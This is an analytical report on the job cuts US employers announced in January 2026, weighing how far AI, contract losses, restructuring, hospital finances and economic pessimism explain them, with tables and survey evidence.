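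Singh (2026), in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI*, pointed out that Pinterest was also competing with TikTok and Meta for advertising budgets. A company in that position might move money into new products whether or not the technology was AI.

Knowing which jobs Pinterest cut would help explain its layoffs. If it cut mostly recruiters or sales staff, for example, that would suggest a different explanation than if it cut content moderators whose work AI can partly do. Pinterest fired two employees who built a tool for tracking the layoffs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*.

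Pinterest's shares fell by around 10% after the announcement, while UPS shares rose on a plan that barely involved AI. Andy Challenger had said that the market appeared to reward companies for mentioning AI. Two companies are too few to settle whether he was right, but they suggest that executives can't count on pleasing shareholders by mentioning it.

### Hospitals

Health care employers announced 17,107 cuts, nearly four times Dow's total. In the January release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said hospitals faced inflation, high labor costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programs for people with low incomes and for older people. He said some were also reducing pay and benefits, but he didn't mention AI.

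A hospital can't set its own price for a Medicare patient, so it can't raise that price when its costs go up, as a shop can try to do. If the government pays less while wages and supplies cost more, the hospital has to find the money somewhere else, even if its beds are full. This kind of financial pressure is different from a weak economy, in which customers stay away.

Hospitals with shrinking budgets were cutting jobs even though health care as a whole was still adding workers. The payroll company ADP estimated that private employers added 22,000 jobs in January, and Wallace reported that hiring in health care was the main reason for the gain.

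This explanation is less certain than those for UPS and Dow because it comes from the firm that counted the cuts, not from the employers. Andy Challenger didn't name any hospitals, and the 17,107 cuts include some at manufacturers, which Medicaid and Medicare payments affect less directly. The release doesn't show how many of the cuts were at hospitals, or how many of those hospitals blamed public insurance.

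### How much did two companies change the total?

Without UPS and Amazon, the January 2026 total falls to 62,435, which is still 25% above the January 2025 total. This comparison is unfair because the 2025 total still includes that month's largest plans.

Leaving the largest employers out of only one year's total can make a comparison between years badly misleading. Suppose that in each of two years, ten companies announce 1,000 job cuts each and two larger companies announce 10,000 each, for a total of 30,000 a year. If someone leaves the two larger companies out of the second year only, that year's total drops to 10,000, and job cuts seem to have fallen by two-thirds.

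A fair comparison would remove the two largest plans from both Januaries. The release doesn't identify the two largest in January 2025, but its industry table can be used to work out an upper limit on their size. The industries with the most cuts that month were technology, with 7,488, and retail, with 6,419. If the firm assigned each plan to one industry, the two largest plans totaled at most 13,907 cuts.

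| Assumed size of the two largest plans of January 2025 | Cuts left in January 2025 | Increase to 62,435 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 49,795 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 44,795 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 39,795 | 57% |
| 13,907, the maximum | 35,888 | 74% |

On a fair comparison, announced cuts therefore rose by more than 25% but no more than 74%. UPS and Amazon inflated the 118% increase in the headlines, but announced cuts also rose without them.

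Most of the remaining increase was in health care, where announced cuts rose by 14,231. Without health care in either year, and without UPS and Amazon in 2026, announced cuts fell 3%, from 46,919 in January 2025 to 45,328 in January 2026. This comparison is also biased because it leaves out the two largest plans only in 2026. Removing the two largest from January 2025 as well could turn the fall into a rise of as much as 37%, so the release can't show whether other employers outside health care were cutting more jobs than the year before.

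## How much of the total can be attributed to AI?

Employers gave AI as the reason for 7,624 of January's 108,435 announced cuts, or 7%. Adding all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts, since AI probably played some part in that decision too, would raise the share to 22%. Little evidence supports a much higher figure. AI had probably already taken over the work of well under 7% of the jobs cut.

### The stated reasons

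The Challenger, Gray & Christmas report lists each job cut under one stated reason. Its breakdown of the January total follows, with the shares for 2025 alongside.

| Stated reason | Cuts in January 2026 | Share of January | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | 28.4% | 1.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% | 21.0% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% | 11.1% |
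| Closings | 12,738 | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Demand downturn | 2,172 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| All other reasons | 2,849 | 2.6% | 38.6% |

The last row was so large in 2025 mainly because it includes DOGE's cuts to the federal government. Contract loss was so large in January because of UPS's 30,000 cuts. Without them, AI's share of the month's total would have been 9.7%.

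AI caused a cut if the employer would have kept the job if AI didn't exist, and nobody outside the company can observe that. The stated reason may differ from the cause, because employers choose their words with shareholders and staff in mind. The firm that tallied the cuts listed a reason for every one in January, although it had put 21,918 cuts in 2025 under "No Reason Provided". Some of the January labels may therefore be its own interpretation of vague announcements.

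Recording only one reason per cut also hides mixed causes. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told Quartz (2026) that a candid company might attribute about 150 of 500 cuts to the automation of particular back-office functions and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Companies rarely offer such a breakdown. If this company mentioned only AI, the AI row would grow by 500 instead of about 150, and if it mentioned only the market, the row wouldn't grow at all.

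The table of reasons for January's cuts does not fully reflect the circumstances at Dow and UPS. Dow lost $2.4 billion in 2025, but the table attributes only 54 cuts to financial loss. UPS expected to make most of its reductions through attrition and buyouts, but the table lists no cuts under buyouts. UPS was also moving work into automated buildings, but contract loss is the only category large enough to include its planned cuts.

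### How high or low could the AI figure go?

AI-related cuts that employers did not attribute to AI are most likely to be listed under restructuring, because the word covers almost any change in how a company organizes its work. If AI caused all 20,044 restructuring cuts in January, the AI total would rise to 27,668, or 26% of all cuts. That is still 724 fewer than employers attributed to market and economic conditions.

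In one respect, this calculation is likely to overstate AI's share. Amazon very likely accounts for four-fifths of the cuts reassigned to AI, and Andy Challenger didn't think AI was the main reason for Amazon's plan.

The 27,668 figure assumes that no employer described an AI-related cut as cost-cutting, a closing or a response to the economy, so it isn't a true maximum. If AI was also behind one in ten of the cuts outside the restructuring, AI and contract-loss rows, the figure rises to about 32,700, or 30% of the total. A strict maximum would include nearly every row, because employers could have left AI out of almost any stated reason, so it wouldn't be useful. The table also excludes jobs that employers eliminated without an announcement.

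The figure could also be too high. That depends almost entirely on Dow, whose plan to cut about 4,500 jobs equals 59% of the cuts attributed to AI. The firm that compiled the figures doesn't publish which category it put each plan in, but most of the other categories are too small to include Dow's. Contract loss has room for only 784 more cuts after UPS's, and restructuring has room for 4,044 after Amazon's. Cost-cutting is also too small.

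If the firm assigned all of Dow's cuts to a single reason, the remaining possibilities are closings, economic conditions and AI. According to the January release, Dow's reason was AI and automation, so Dow's cuts very probably make up more than half of the AI figure. Without them, 3,124 cuts remain. Pinterest accounts for fewer than 780 of those, so at least 2,344 came from employers not named in the release.

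| What counts as an AI cut | Cuts in January | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The AI row without Dow | 3,124 | 2.9% |
| The AI row | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| The AI row and Amazon | 23,624 | 21.8% |
| The AI row and all restructuring | 27,668 | 25.5% |

AI's share of the total is therefore about 3% or about 22%, depending on whether the cuts at two companies are attributed to it. Both companies had other reasons to cut jobs, and neither said how many of those jobs it would have kept without AI.

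### The case that employers overstated AI

Many researchers and analysts suspected in January that companies were AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs they were making for other reasons. *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, by the market research firm Forrester, describes a story that its analysts hear in some version from clients every week. The chief executive has said that the company will lay off 20% of its staff and replace them with AI, and the client wants to know how. When the analysts ask whether the company has a mature AI application ready to do the work, "nine out of 10 times" it has none and hasn't started on one. Forrester concluded that most of the layoffs were financially driven and that AI was "just the scapegoat".

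This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A company with a working system has little need to ask Forrester how to replace its staff, so these conversations leave out the employers that might contradict the claim. Forrester gave no number of clients, and it sells advice to the kind of companies it describes. Its conclusion also doesn't quite follow. The chief executive in the story apparently wants layoffs because of AI, so AI is a real reason for them, even if it may be a foolish one.

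A survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman gives Forrester some support. According to Tom's Hardware, it found that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI instead of using it across the business, so most probably couldn't have replaced a large part of their workforce with AI. But the companies announcing AI layoffs may be further along than most.

The research firm Oxford Economics argued on 7 January that companies weren't replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected some of trying "to dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). Investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past overhiring. The firm noted that employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, while 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs each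 month.

Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing labor at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, because the remaining workers would each be producing more. Productivity growth generally wasn't accelerating.

Looking for a rise in productivity is a sensible test for mass replacement, but it can't detect replacement on the scale employers were claiming. The US has more than 150 million payroll jobs. If AI had fully taken over the work of 55,000 people with no loss of output, national productivity would have risen by less than 0.04%, far too little to notice. The lack of a productivity boom is therefore evidence against AI eliminating millions of jobs, but not evidence that the 7,624 cuts attributed to AI in January were mislabeled.

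Gains from new technology can also take years to appear in the statistics, as Oxford Economics acknowledged. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures.

Wharton professor Peter Cappelli objected that companies were only expecting AI to take over the work, which is largely true of Dow's announcement. He also told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to lift their share prices but never carried out. Investors eventually realized this, and share prices stopped rising after such announcements. If investors learn to discount claims about AI in the same way, companies will have less to gain from making them.

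Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told The New York Times that announcing layoffs in anticipation of AI lets executives claim to be "cutting-edge" and to have found savings, according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*. This fits Andy Challenger's remark that the market seemed to reward mentions of AI.

An incentive to exaggerate AI's role doesn't prove that a given company did so. The most direct evidence would be an admission. The Biggish, a technology site, reported on a survey of 1,000 managers by the job-search company Resume.org, in which 59% said their firms presented cuts as AI-driven because this played better with investors than economic pressure or overhiring. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced workers. But a manager who admits to emphasizing AI hasn't necessarily invented its role in the cuts.

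Some companies with good results didn't mention AI when they announced layoffs. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, cut 1,700 jobs in January to reduce layers of management and let engineers do their work, according to Quartz. Amazon gave almost the same explanation in a memo that month. Together the two plans covered more than twice as many jobs as the entire AI category, so the incentive to mention AI can't have been overwhelming.

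### Cutting jobs for AI that isn't doing the work yet

AI can lead to layoffs even if it can't yet do the work. Employers may make these anticipatory layoffs because they hope to automate the work later, or to pay for AI investment. Either kind of cut might never have happened without AI. People who argue about AI washing often leave out both kinds, because they assume that a layoff is due to AI only if AI can already do the job.

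The best evidence on the first kind comes from the survey of executives that Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. In that survey, 60% said they had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that another 29% said they were hiring fewer people for that reason. If those answers are sincere, only about one executive in ten had done neither. Executives may exaggerate in surveys as they do in press releases, although they have less reason to when investors can't connect an answer to a company.

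Chief financial officers gave a similar picture of their plans for 2026. A Duke University survey of 750 of them, released in March, found that 44% of the companies planned AI-related cuts that year, or about 502,000 jobs according to Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026). John Graham, who directs the survey, said the productivity gains executives saw were "more of a wish than a realized fact" (Fortune, 2026). Through November, employers cited AI for fewer than a third as many cuts as the survey implied. The finance chiefs may still have been right, since a company can shrink without announcing it or announce a cut without mentioning AI.

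The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and 80% reported workforce reductions. The companies that had cut staff weren't getting a higher return on their investment, according to Angelo (2026). If AI had already been doing the work of the people who left, the savings on wages should have raised returns at least somewhat. The lack of any correlation suggests that many of these companies cut staff too early. Forrester predicted in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* that employers would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI.

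Spending on AI can lead to layoffs even if the technology never does anyone's work. Andy Challenger argued in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Worldwide corporate investment in AI was on course to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to the same article. The New York Times reported that many analysts thought Amazon was laying people off to save money for AI, and Pinterest said it was moving resources to AI teams.

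Whether to count these layoffs depends on the question. They are evidence only of what executives believed or wanted to buy, so they should be left out when asking whether AI could do people's jobs in January 2026. If the question is whether people lost their jobs because of the AI boom, they should be included, along with at least part of Amazon's plan.

These layoffs may also be easier to reverse than those caused by ordinary automation. An employer that overestimated AI may have to rehire, as Forrester predicted, and one that cut staff to pay for data centers could hire again once it stops building them.

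Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that there was "some AI washing" and also "some real displacement", but that he didn't know the percentages, according to Fortune. His company profits if employers believe that AI can replace workers, so his remark about AI washing is more telling than the one about displacement.

### The case that employers understated AI

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI, since doing so can frighten remaining staff, anger unions and attract attention from politicians. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) describes internal Amazon documents, first reported by The New York Times, in which the company deliberately avoided words such as "automation" and "AI". The documents set out plans to automate 75% of Amazon's US warehouse and logistics operations, which could eliminate up to 600,000 current or future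 jobs by 2033.

This is good evidence that Amazon, at least, chooses its words carefully, so the absence of AI from its January memo is less informative. But the documents are about warehouse work, which depends heavily on robots, and the January cuts were in offices. Andy Jassy's public prediction about AI and jobs also shows that Amazon didn't always avoid the subject.

No AI-related cuts in January 2026 can have been counted under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", because that category was empty that month. Some may have been counted there in 2025, when it contained 20,219 cuts, more than a third as many as the AI row. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) gave the same figure for the period through September, so the firm added nothing to the category in the last three months of the year.

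In the fourth quarter of 2025, employers began to cite AI much more often as a reason for job cuts. They had cited it for 17,375 cuts by the end of September and 54,836 by the end of December. The difference, 37,461, is 14% of all the cuts they announced that quarter. AI's share fell to 7% in January, which doesn't fit the idea that AI caused that month's surge.

More seriously, the Challenger count leaves out jobs that employers don't fill. An accounting department that loses four people a year and replaces two of them shrinks without announcing a layoff, so the count misses the two lost jobs even if AI made them unnecessary. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, but Lichtenberg pointed out that this total also excludes hiring freezes and attrition. Using a separate model of the net effect on employment, the bank estimated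 a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026.

Any vacancies that employers left unfilled because of AI matter a great deal for understanding how AI is affecting work. But the 108,435 job cuts announced in January don't include them, so they can't explain why announced cuts rose.

### Shapiro's estimate

David Shapiro tried to measure the hidden job losses from AI and estimated that it destroyed 200,000 to 300,000 US jobs in 2025. In one method, he compared job cuts with those in 2017 to 2019 and attributed to AI the 150,000 to 230,000 additional cuts that he couldn't otherwise explain.

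This method's estimate is only as reliable as its starting point, and the firm's historical table lets us try another. Shapiro started with an increase of about 690,000 cuts, so he must have attributed between 460,000 and 540,000 of them to other causes to reach his remainder.

In 2023 and 2024, however, employers announced an average of 741,518 job cuts a year. Against that baseline, the excess in 2025 is about 465,000. Subtracting the same other causes leaves between −75,000 and 5,000 cuts to attribute to AI. This estimate is too low, because interest rates were already high in 2023 and 2024, so it partly subtracts their effect twice. The baseline may also include some AI cuts. Still, changing the baseline years can move the result from 230,000 to below zero, so it isn't a measurement of the cuts AI caused.

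Another check is to apply the method to 2023, when AI can't have caused many layoffs. Announced cuts that year were about 205,000 above the 2017 to 2019 average. ChatGPT was in its first full year, and employers cited AI for just 16,989 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined. DOGE and the 2025 tariffs came later, so they can't explain the excess either. Something other than AI was keeping announced cuts well above their old level, and it may well have continued into 2025.

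Shapiro's estimate for the whole of 2025 was also lower than his earlier estimate for part of the year. In August 2025, he wrote that he had evidence of 300,000 to 500,000 jobs lost that year to AI and automation. A total for twelve months should normally be higher than one for seven, but the earlier range includes other kinds of automation, which may explain part of the difference.

Shapiro may still be right that the official reasons miss some of AI's effect. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs lost a month would come to 132,000 over a year, which is more than employers attributed to AI in 2025 but less than Shapiro's lowest figure. Goldman's estimate is a net loss in selected industries during a later period, so it isn't strictly comparable.

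### Research on AI and employment

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing occupations. They score each occupation by its *exposure* to AI, meaning how much of its work current AI systems could in principle do or help with. Customer service scores high, for example, and construction scores low. They then check whether employment has weakened more in the more exposed occupations.

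In the best-known study of this type, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined exposure scores with employment records from the payroll company ADP, according to a Brookings review of the research. They found that employment had declined for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to other workers. Their first paper used data through August 2025. The effect persisted in an update with data through April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

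Brynjolfsson tested several other explanations for why young people did worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others. High interest rates should have hurt construction most, but construction has little exposure to AI. The pattern also remained after he excluded the technology sector, which had overhired during the pandemic, and after he accounted for remote work. Oxford Economics had proposed that the weak market for graduates was due to the economic cycle and a glut of people with degrees. A glut could explain why graduates in general were struggling, but it doesn't easily explain why young people did worse in exposed occupations.

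However, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) looked at workers of all ages in the government's monthly household survey and divided them into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Since 2022, the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were causing widespread layoffs, the rate should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group. SIEPR concluded that the whole labor market was softening and that AI's effect was probably still small.

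These findings are compatible. Entry-level workers are a small part of any exposed group, so they can fare badly without changing the group's average much. Companies can also reduce junior employment by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found more direct signs of weaker hiring. They combined the household survey and JOLTS with a measure of AI exposure from OpenAI and a measure of AI adoption from Lightcast, a labor-market data company. Since the arrival of large language models, the chance of finding a job or moving to a new one had fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for others. Those who stayed in their jobs were changing what they did more often than before. Companies appear to be hiring less and rearranging work among the people they already have.

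Exposure scores are imprecise, and the choice of score can change the answer. The Budget Lab at Yale found no strong link between an industry's exposure to AI and changes in employment, while economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that exposure was associated with rising unemployment. *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026* says the difference most likely came from how the two teams measured exposure.

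None of these studies examined the January announcements, but they make some explanations more plausible than others. The evidence that AI is affecting jobs is strongest for the hiring of young people into office work, but more than a quarter of the job cuts announced in January were among drivers, package handlers and other operational staff at UPS.

### What happened to the AI figure later in 2026?

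Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21% of the total, and for 20,992 in November alone, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a brief by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The totals for the months between January and November varied erratically rather than rising steadily.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
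|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 37,461 | 259,948 | 14% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February to July 2026 | 105,089 | 368,598 | 29% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Job cuts that employers attributed to AI peaked in May, at 38,579 of 97,006. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts that month, according to CME Group (2026), so most of the AI cuts were probably theirs. By October the AI figure had fallen to 1,265, the lowest of the year.

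AI systems didn't become less capable between May and October, and employers didn't stop using them. The share of US businesses using AI rose 0.4 percentage points to 25% in the Goldman report that Lichtenberg described. The monthly AI figure therefore can't be a good measure of how much work AI is taking over. It depends heavily on which large companies announce cuts that month and how they explain them. January's 7% has the same weakness, and it would have been about 3% if Dow had announced its cuts in February.

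The later figures do weaken one argument that employers hid many AI cuts in January. If companies were afraid of congressional hearings, as Shapiro believed, they wouldn't have named AI as the reason for more than 100,000 cuts in six months. They may have been more cautious in January and relaxed once others had named AI. But for AI's share of cuts in January to match its share from February to July, AI would have to have caused about 30,900 January cuts. That is more than employers attributed to AI and restructuring combined that month, so they would also have had to disguise AI cuts as closings or as responses to the economy.

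The later figures also don't prove that AI was replacing people on the scale that employers claimed. "We are not seeing that in the labor data," the Lightcast economist Elena Magrini told Human Resources Director. Many of the announcements still concerned the future. Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way" in November, and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it as part of long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble's plan, for example, runs to 2030. Even in November, employers attributed about a third of all cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI.

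AI has improved a great deal since January, and an employer that cited it in November may have had better grounds than Dow did. But if Andy Challenger was right that companies had settled most of the January plans by the end of 2025, they based those decisions on what AI could do then, or what they hoped it would do later.

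## Did the cuts show that employers expected a weak economy?

The cuts are weak evidence of what employers expected. In a survey from autumn 2025, more chief executives expected the economy to worsen than to improve, but very few expected a recession. By February 2026 they were much more optimistic, yet almost as many planned to reduce staff as in the autumn. UPS and Amazon, which announced 42% of January's cuts, had reasons that didn't depend on a bad year ahead.

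### Andy Challenger's argument

In the January release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger reasoned that employers had settled most of their plans by late 2025, which suggested to him that they were "less-than-optimistic" about the year ahead. With its unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. Employers planned most of January's cuts at the end of 2025.
2. An employer that plans job cuts expects a weak economy.
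3. Employers were therefore pessimistic about the economy in 2026.

He may have meant something milder. "Outlook" can refer to a company's own prospects, and someone who is less than optimistic may expect only an average year. But Futurism and others used his remark to explain the cuts, and it explains them only if he meant that employers expected trouble.

The claim that the cuts were planned by the end of 2025 is probably right. Amazon would have needed more than a few weeks to decide which 16,000 jobs to eliminate, and it described its January cuts as the rest of a reorganization from October. UPS may have planned its cuts before then, since it had decided a year earlier to handle fewer Amazon packages.

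The idea that planned cuts show an employer has a poor view of the economy is much weaker. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may cut jobs because its old forecast was wrong, whatever it expects now. Another may want a higher profit margin or expect AI to save labor. A hospital loses income when Medicaid pays less, even during a boom. UPS forecast higher revenue for 2026 the same day it announced up to 30,000 cuts.

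Of the large employers, Dow best fits the argument that the cuts showed employers expected a weak economy, since it was losing money and its chief executive described a long slump. But a slump in chemicals isn't the same as a weak national economy, and the firm that tallied the layoffs very probably listed Dow's cuts under AI.

A count of announced cuts is also a poor guide to what employers in general expect, because it mostly misses those that expect a good year. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025) reports that in a November 2025 survey of 548 finance chiefs, 15% of companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 and 59% planned to expand it.

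### How many cuts had an economic reason?

The economy's share of the January total depends on which stated reasons count as economic. Employers attributed 28,392 cuts to market and economic conditions. Adding five other reasons that could reflect a weak economy raises the figure to 47,482.

| Reasons included | Cuts in January | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | 26% |
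| The above, plus weak demand, financial loss and tariffs | 30,912 | 29% |
| The above, plus cost-cutting | 34,744 | 32% |
| The above, plus closings | 47,482 | 44% |

Weak demand is the safest reason to add, although one company can lose customers while the economy grows. Financial loss and tariffs are more doubtful, because a badly run company can lose money in any year and a tariff raises costs even if customers keep buying. But these two reasons together add only 348 cuts.

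Cost-cutting and closings make a larger difference. A profitable company may cut costs just to become more profitable. A shop may close because its customers have less money, or because its lease has run out or its owner is merging two sites. Closings account for 12,738 cuts, so the 44% figure depends heavily on a category that may or may not reflect a weak economy.

Even "market and economic conditions" can refer to the past. A manufacturer that lost orders in 2025 might cut staff in January and give this reason, while expecting orders to recover by the summer.

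The definition also affects whether January looks unusual. In January, employers cited market and economic conditions for 35% more cuts than the 2025 monthly average of about 21,100. On the broad count, January was only 3% above the 2025 average of about 45,900. It would also be reasonable to include bankruptcy, which employers cited for 38,883 cuts in 2025 and none in January. That would put January about 3% below average.

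The economic explanation looks strongest without the two largest plans, those of UPS and Amazon. The firm very likely listed UPS under contract loss and Amazon under restructuring. If so, employers blamed market and economic conditions for 45% of the other 62,435 cuts. The broad count, which also includes reasons close to the economy, covers 76%.

### What did executives expect?

Surveys are better evidence of expectations than layoffs because they include companies that weren't cutting jobs. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 130 chief executives between 22 September and 6 October 2025, shortly before employers are thought to have settled their plans for the January layoffs. According to its report, *CEO Confidence Ticked Down to Further Below Neutral in Q4* (2025), 38% expected economic conditions to worsen over the next six months and 24% expected them to improve.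 Over the next 12 to 18 months, 64% expected a mild slowdown with slightly more inflation, and only 4% expected a recession.

This is good evidence for Andy Challenger's conclusion that employers were "less than optimistic," but not for the reasoning he used to reach it. These executives were a little more positive about their own industries, where 33% expected conditions to improve and 28% expected them to worsen.

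Another survey, apparently from the end of 2025, shows the same difference between respondents' views of the economy and of their own companies. Only 28% of the executives and senior accountants who answered were optimistic about the US economy, but confidence in their own companies had improved, according to Business Journal Daily. Some of the other 72% were presumably neutral rather than pessimistic.

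Finance chiefs were calmer. They rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100 in a quarterly survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The average was 60.2 in the survey conducted from 11 November to 1 December 2025. That was down from 62.9 in the previous quarter and 66 at the end of 2024, according to WSAU, a Wisconsin radio station.

The Richmond Fed reported that the finance chiefs expected the economy to grow by 1.9% over the next four quarters and put the chance of negative growth at 13.6%. About 47% expected demand for their own goods and services to rise over the next 12 months, and 37% expected it to stay the same. The remaining 16% or so expected a fall or gave no clear answer.

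But 17% of the companies were laying off workers or leaving jobs unfilled, and their most common reason was uncertainty about demand. This supports a weaker version of the pessimism argument. A company that thinks a good year and a bad one are equally likely may still avoid hiring people it might soon have to dismiss.

The most relevant survey is the Business Roundtable's, because it covers chief executives of very large companies, and such companies made the largest layoff announcements in January. The association asks them whether they expect their company's sales, capital spending and employment to rise or fall over the next six months. For each item, it subtracts the percentage who expect a decrease from the percentage who expect an increase, then adds 50. A score above 50 means that more executives expect an increase than a decrease.

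For its *CEO Economic Outlook Index* (2025), Business Roundtable surveyed 164 chief executives between 21 November and 5 December 2025. Their expectations scored 120 for sales, 79 for capital investment and 41 for employment. These scores mean that the share of executives who expected higher sales exceeded the share who expected lower sales by 70 percentage points, but the share who expected a smaller workforce exceeded the share who expected a larger one by 9 points.

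A survey of leaders of large companies is the best evidence against treating planned cuts as a sign of a poor outlook. When employers were supposedly settling their January plans, many of these leaders expected to sell more with fewer people. Axios' *CEO sentiment improves despite gloomy hiring outlook* (2025) reports that 35% expected to shrink their workforce, up from 21% a year earlier. However, the executives weren't asked to adjust for inflation, so some of the sales growth they expected may have come from higher prices.

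If companies planned cuts mainly because of a poor outlook, fewer should plan them when the outlook improves. The Conference Board's surveys allow a rough test of this. A score above 50 on its confidence measure means that positive answers outnumber negative ones.

| Date of survey | Confidence | Chief executives planning to reduce staff |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 | 28% |
| July 2025 | 49 | 34% |
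| September to October 2025 | 48 | 29% |
| February 2026 | 59 | 27% |

Confidence rose sharply between the first two surveys, as the New Jersey business association NJBIA reported, but so did the share of executives planning job cuts. The February survey, reported in The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence*, ran from 3 to 16 February, when the January layoffs were in the news. Since autumn, the share of executives who expected the economy to worsen had fallen from 38% to 13%, but the share planning job cuts had fallen by only two percentage points.

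Companies may need a few months to act on a change in outlook, so pessimism in spring 2025 could explain why more of them planned cuts in July. Four surveys are too few to rule this out. The surveys also weight each executive equally, whether the company plans to cut ten jobs or 16,000. Still, the share planning cuts stayed between 27% and 34% while confidence moved by 25 points, so most of those plans probably had some other cause.

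Other surveys from early 2026 also showed optimism. The overall index in Business Roundtable's *CEO Economic Outlook Index* (2026) rose from 80 to 89, above its long-term average of 83. In the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026), finance chiefs raised their growth forecast to 2.1%, and nearly 60% expected demand to increase. Among companies that were laying people off or leaving jobs unfilled, 58.6% cited financial constraints, which can affect a company even when the economy is growing.

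### Growth with little hiring

A company can expect higher sales and still need fewer workers. Suppose a toy maker expects to raise its prices by 3% and sell 2% more toys. Its revenue would grow by about 5%, but if each employee also produced 3% more, it would need about 1% fewer employees.

Finance chiefs gave similar answers in a survey that seems to date from the end of 2025. CFO Leadership's *CFO Optimism Improves As Pressures Wane* reports that 69% expected higher profits over the next year, up from 57% the quarter before, but only 41% expected to add staff.

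Tariffs are one reason why higher sales might not lead to more hiring. In the Conference Board's February survey, 71% of chief executives said tariffs had raised their costs: 44% had passed the increase on to customers or intended to, and 27% had absorbed it. A company that absorbs higher costs makes less profit unless it saves elsewhere, and payroll is an obvious place to cut. If it describes its layoffs as cost-cutting, they won't appear under tariffs, so the count of 294 cuts in that category may be too low.

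The labor market was already weak in late 2025, mainly because companies were hiring so little. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate in December to between 3.5% and 3.75% because of this weakness, the trade publication CFO Dive reported. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that week that few people were changing jobs and that jobs were getting harder to find, but that "actual layoffs appear to be low". The rate cut made borrowing cheaper, which would normally improve the outlook for 2026.

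Economic growth had also slowed more than commentators realized in February. Mohamed El-Erian had said that the layoffs came while the economy was growing at about 4%. Later data put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 0.2%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Some employers may have noticed the slowdown in their own orders before it appeared in official statistics. But a federal government shutdown also held down growth that quarter, so private business was stronger than the figure suggests.

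### AI and a poor outlook together

AI and pessimism about the economy can both contribute to the same layoff. Suppose an insurer wants to spend $5 million on AI. If it expects a good year, it can pay for the AI out of rising revenue. If it expects a flat year, it has to find the money elsewhere, so it eliminates 50 jobs that cost $100,000 each. The insurer would have kept those jobs if it hadn't wanted to spend the money on AI, or if it had expected a better year.

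Surveys of executives suggest that such combinations were common. In the Conference Board's autumn survey, 52% of executives said their main reason for investing in AI was to cut costs and improve efficiency, about twice the share who named new products and services. Earlier in 2025, roughly nine in ten chief executives planned to use technology that raises productivity to hold down costs, according to CFO Dive.

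Joshua Bolten, who heads the Business Roundtable, also cited several causes for his members' weak hiring plans: economic uncertainty, productivity gains from AI and the cost of tariffs. He urged the government to lower tariffs in the same statement, so he had a reason to emphasize them but less reason to bring up AI.

Companies often give more than one reason for cutting jobs when they can. In a September 2025 survey by the Richmond Fed, 17% of firms in its region expected to reduce employment over the next year. Of those firms, 60% cited increases in other costs and 49% cited an expected fall in demand, so at least some cited both. Manufacturers were more worried about the economy, with 80% citing economic uncertainty. Most of the firms that expected to shrink planned to do so through attrition, which companies often don't announce.

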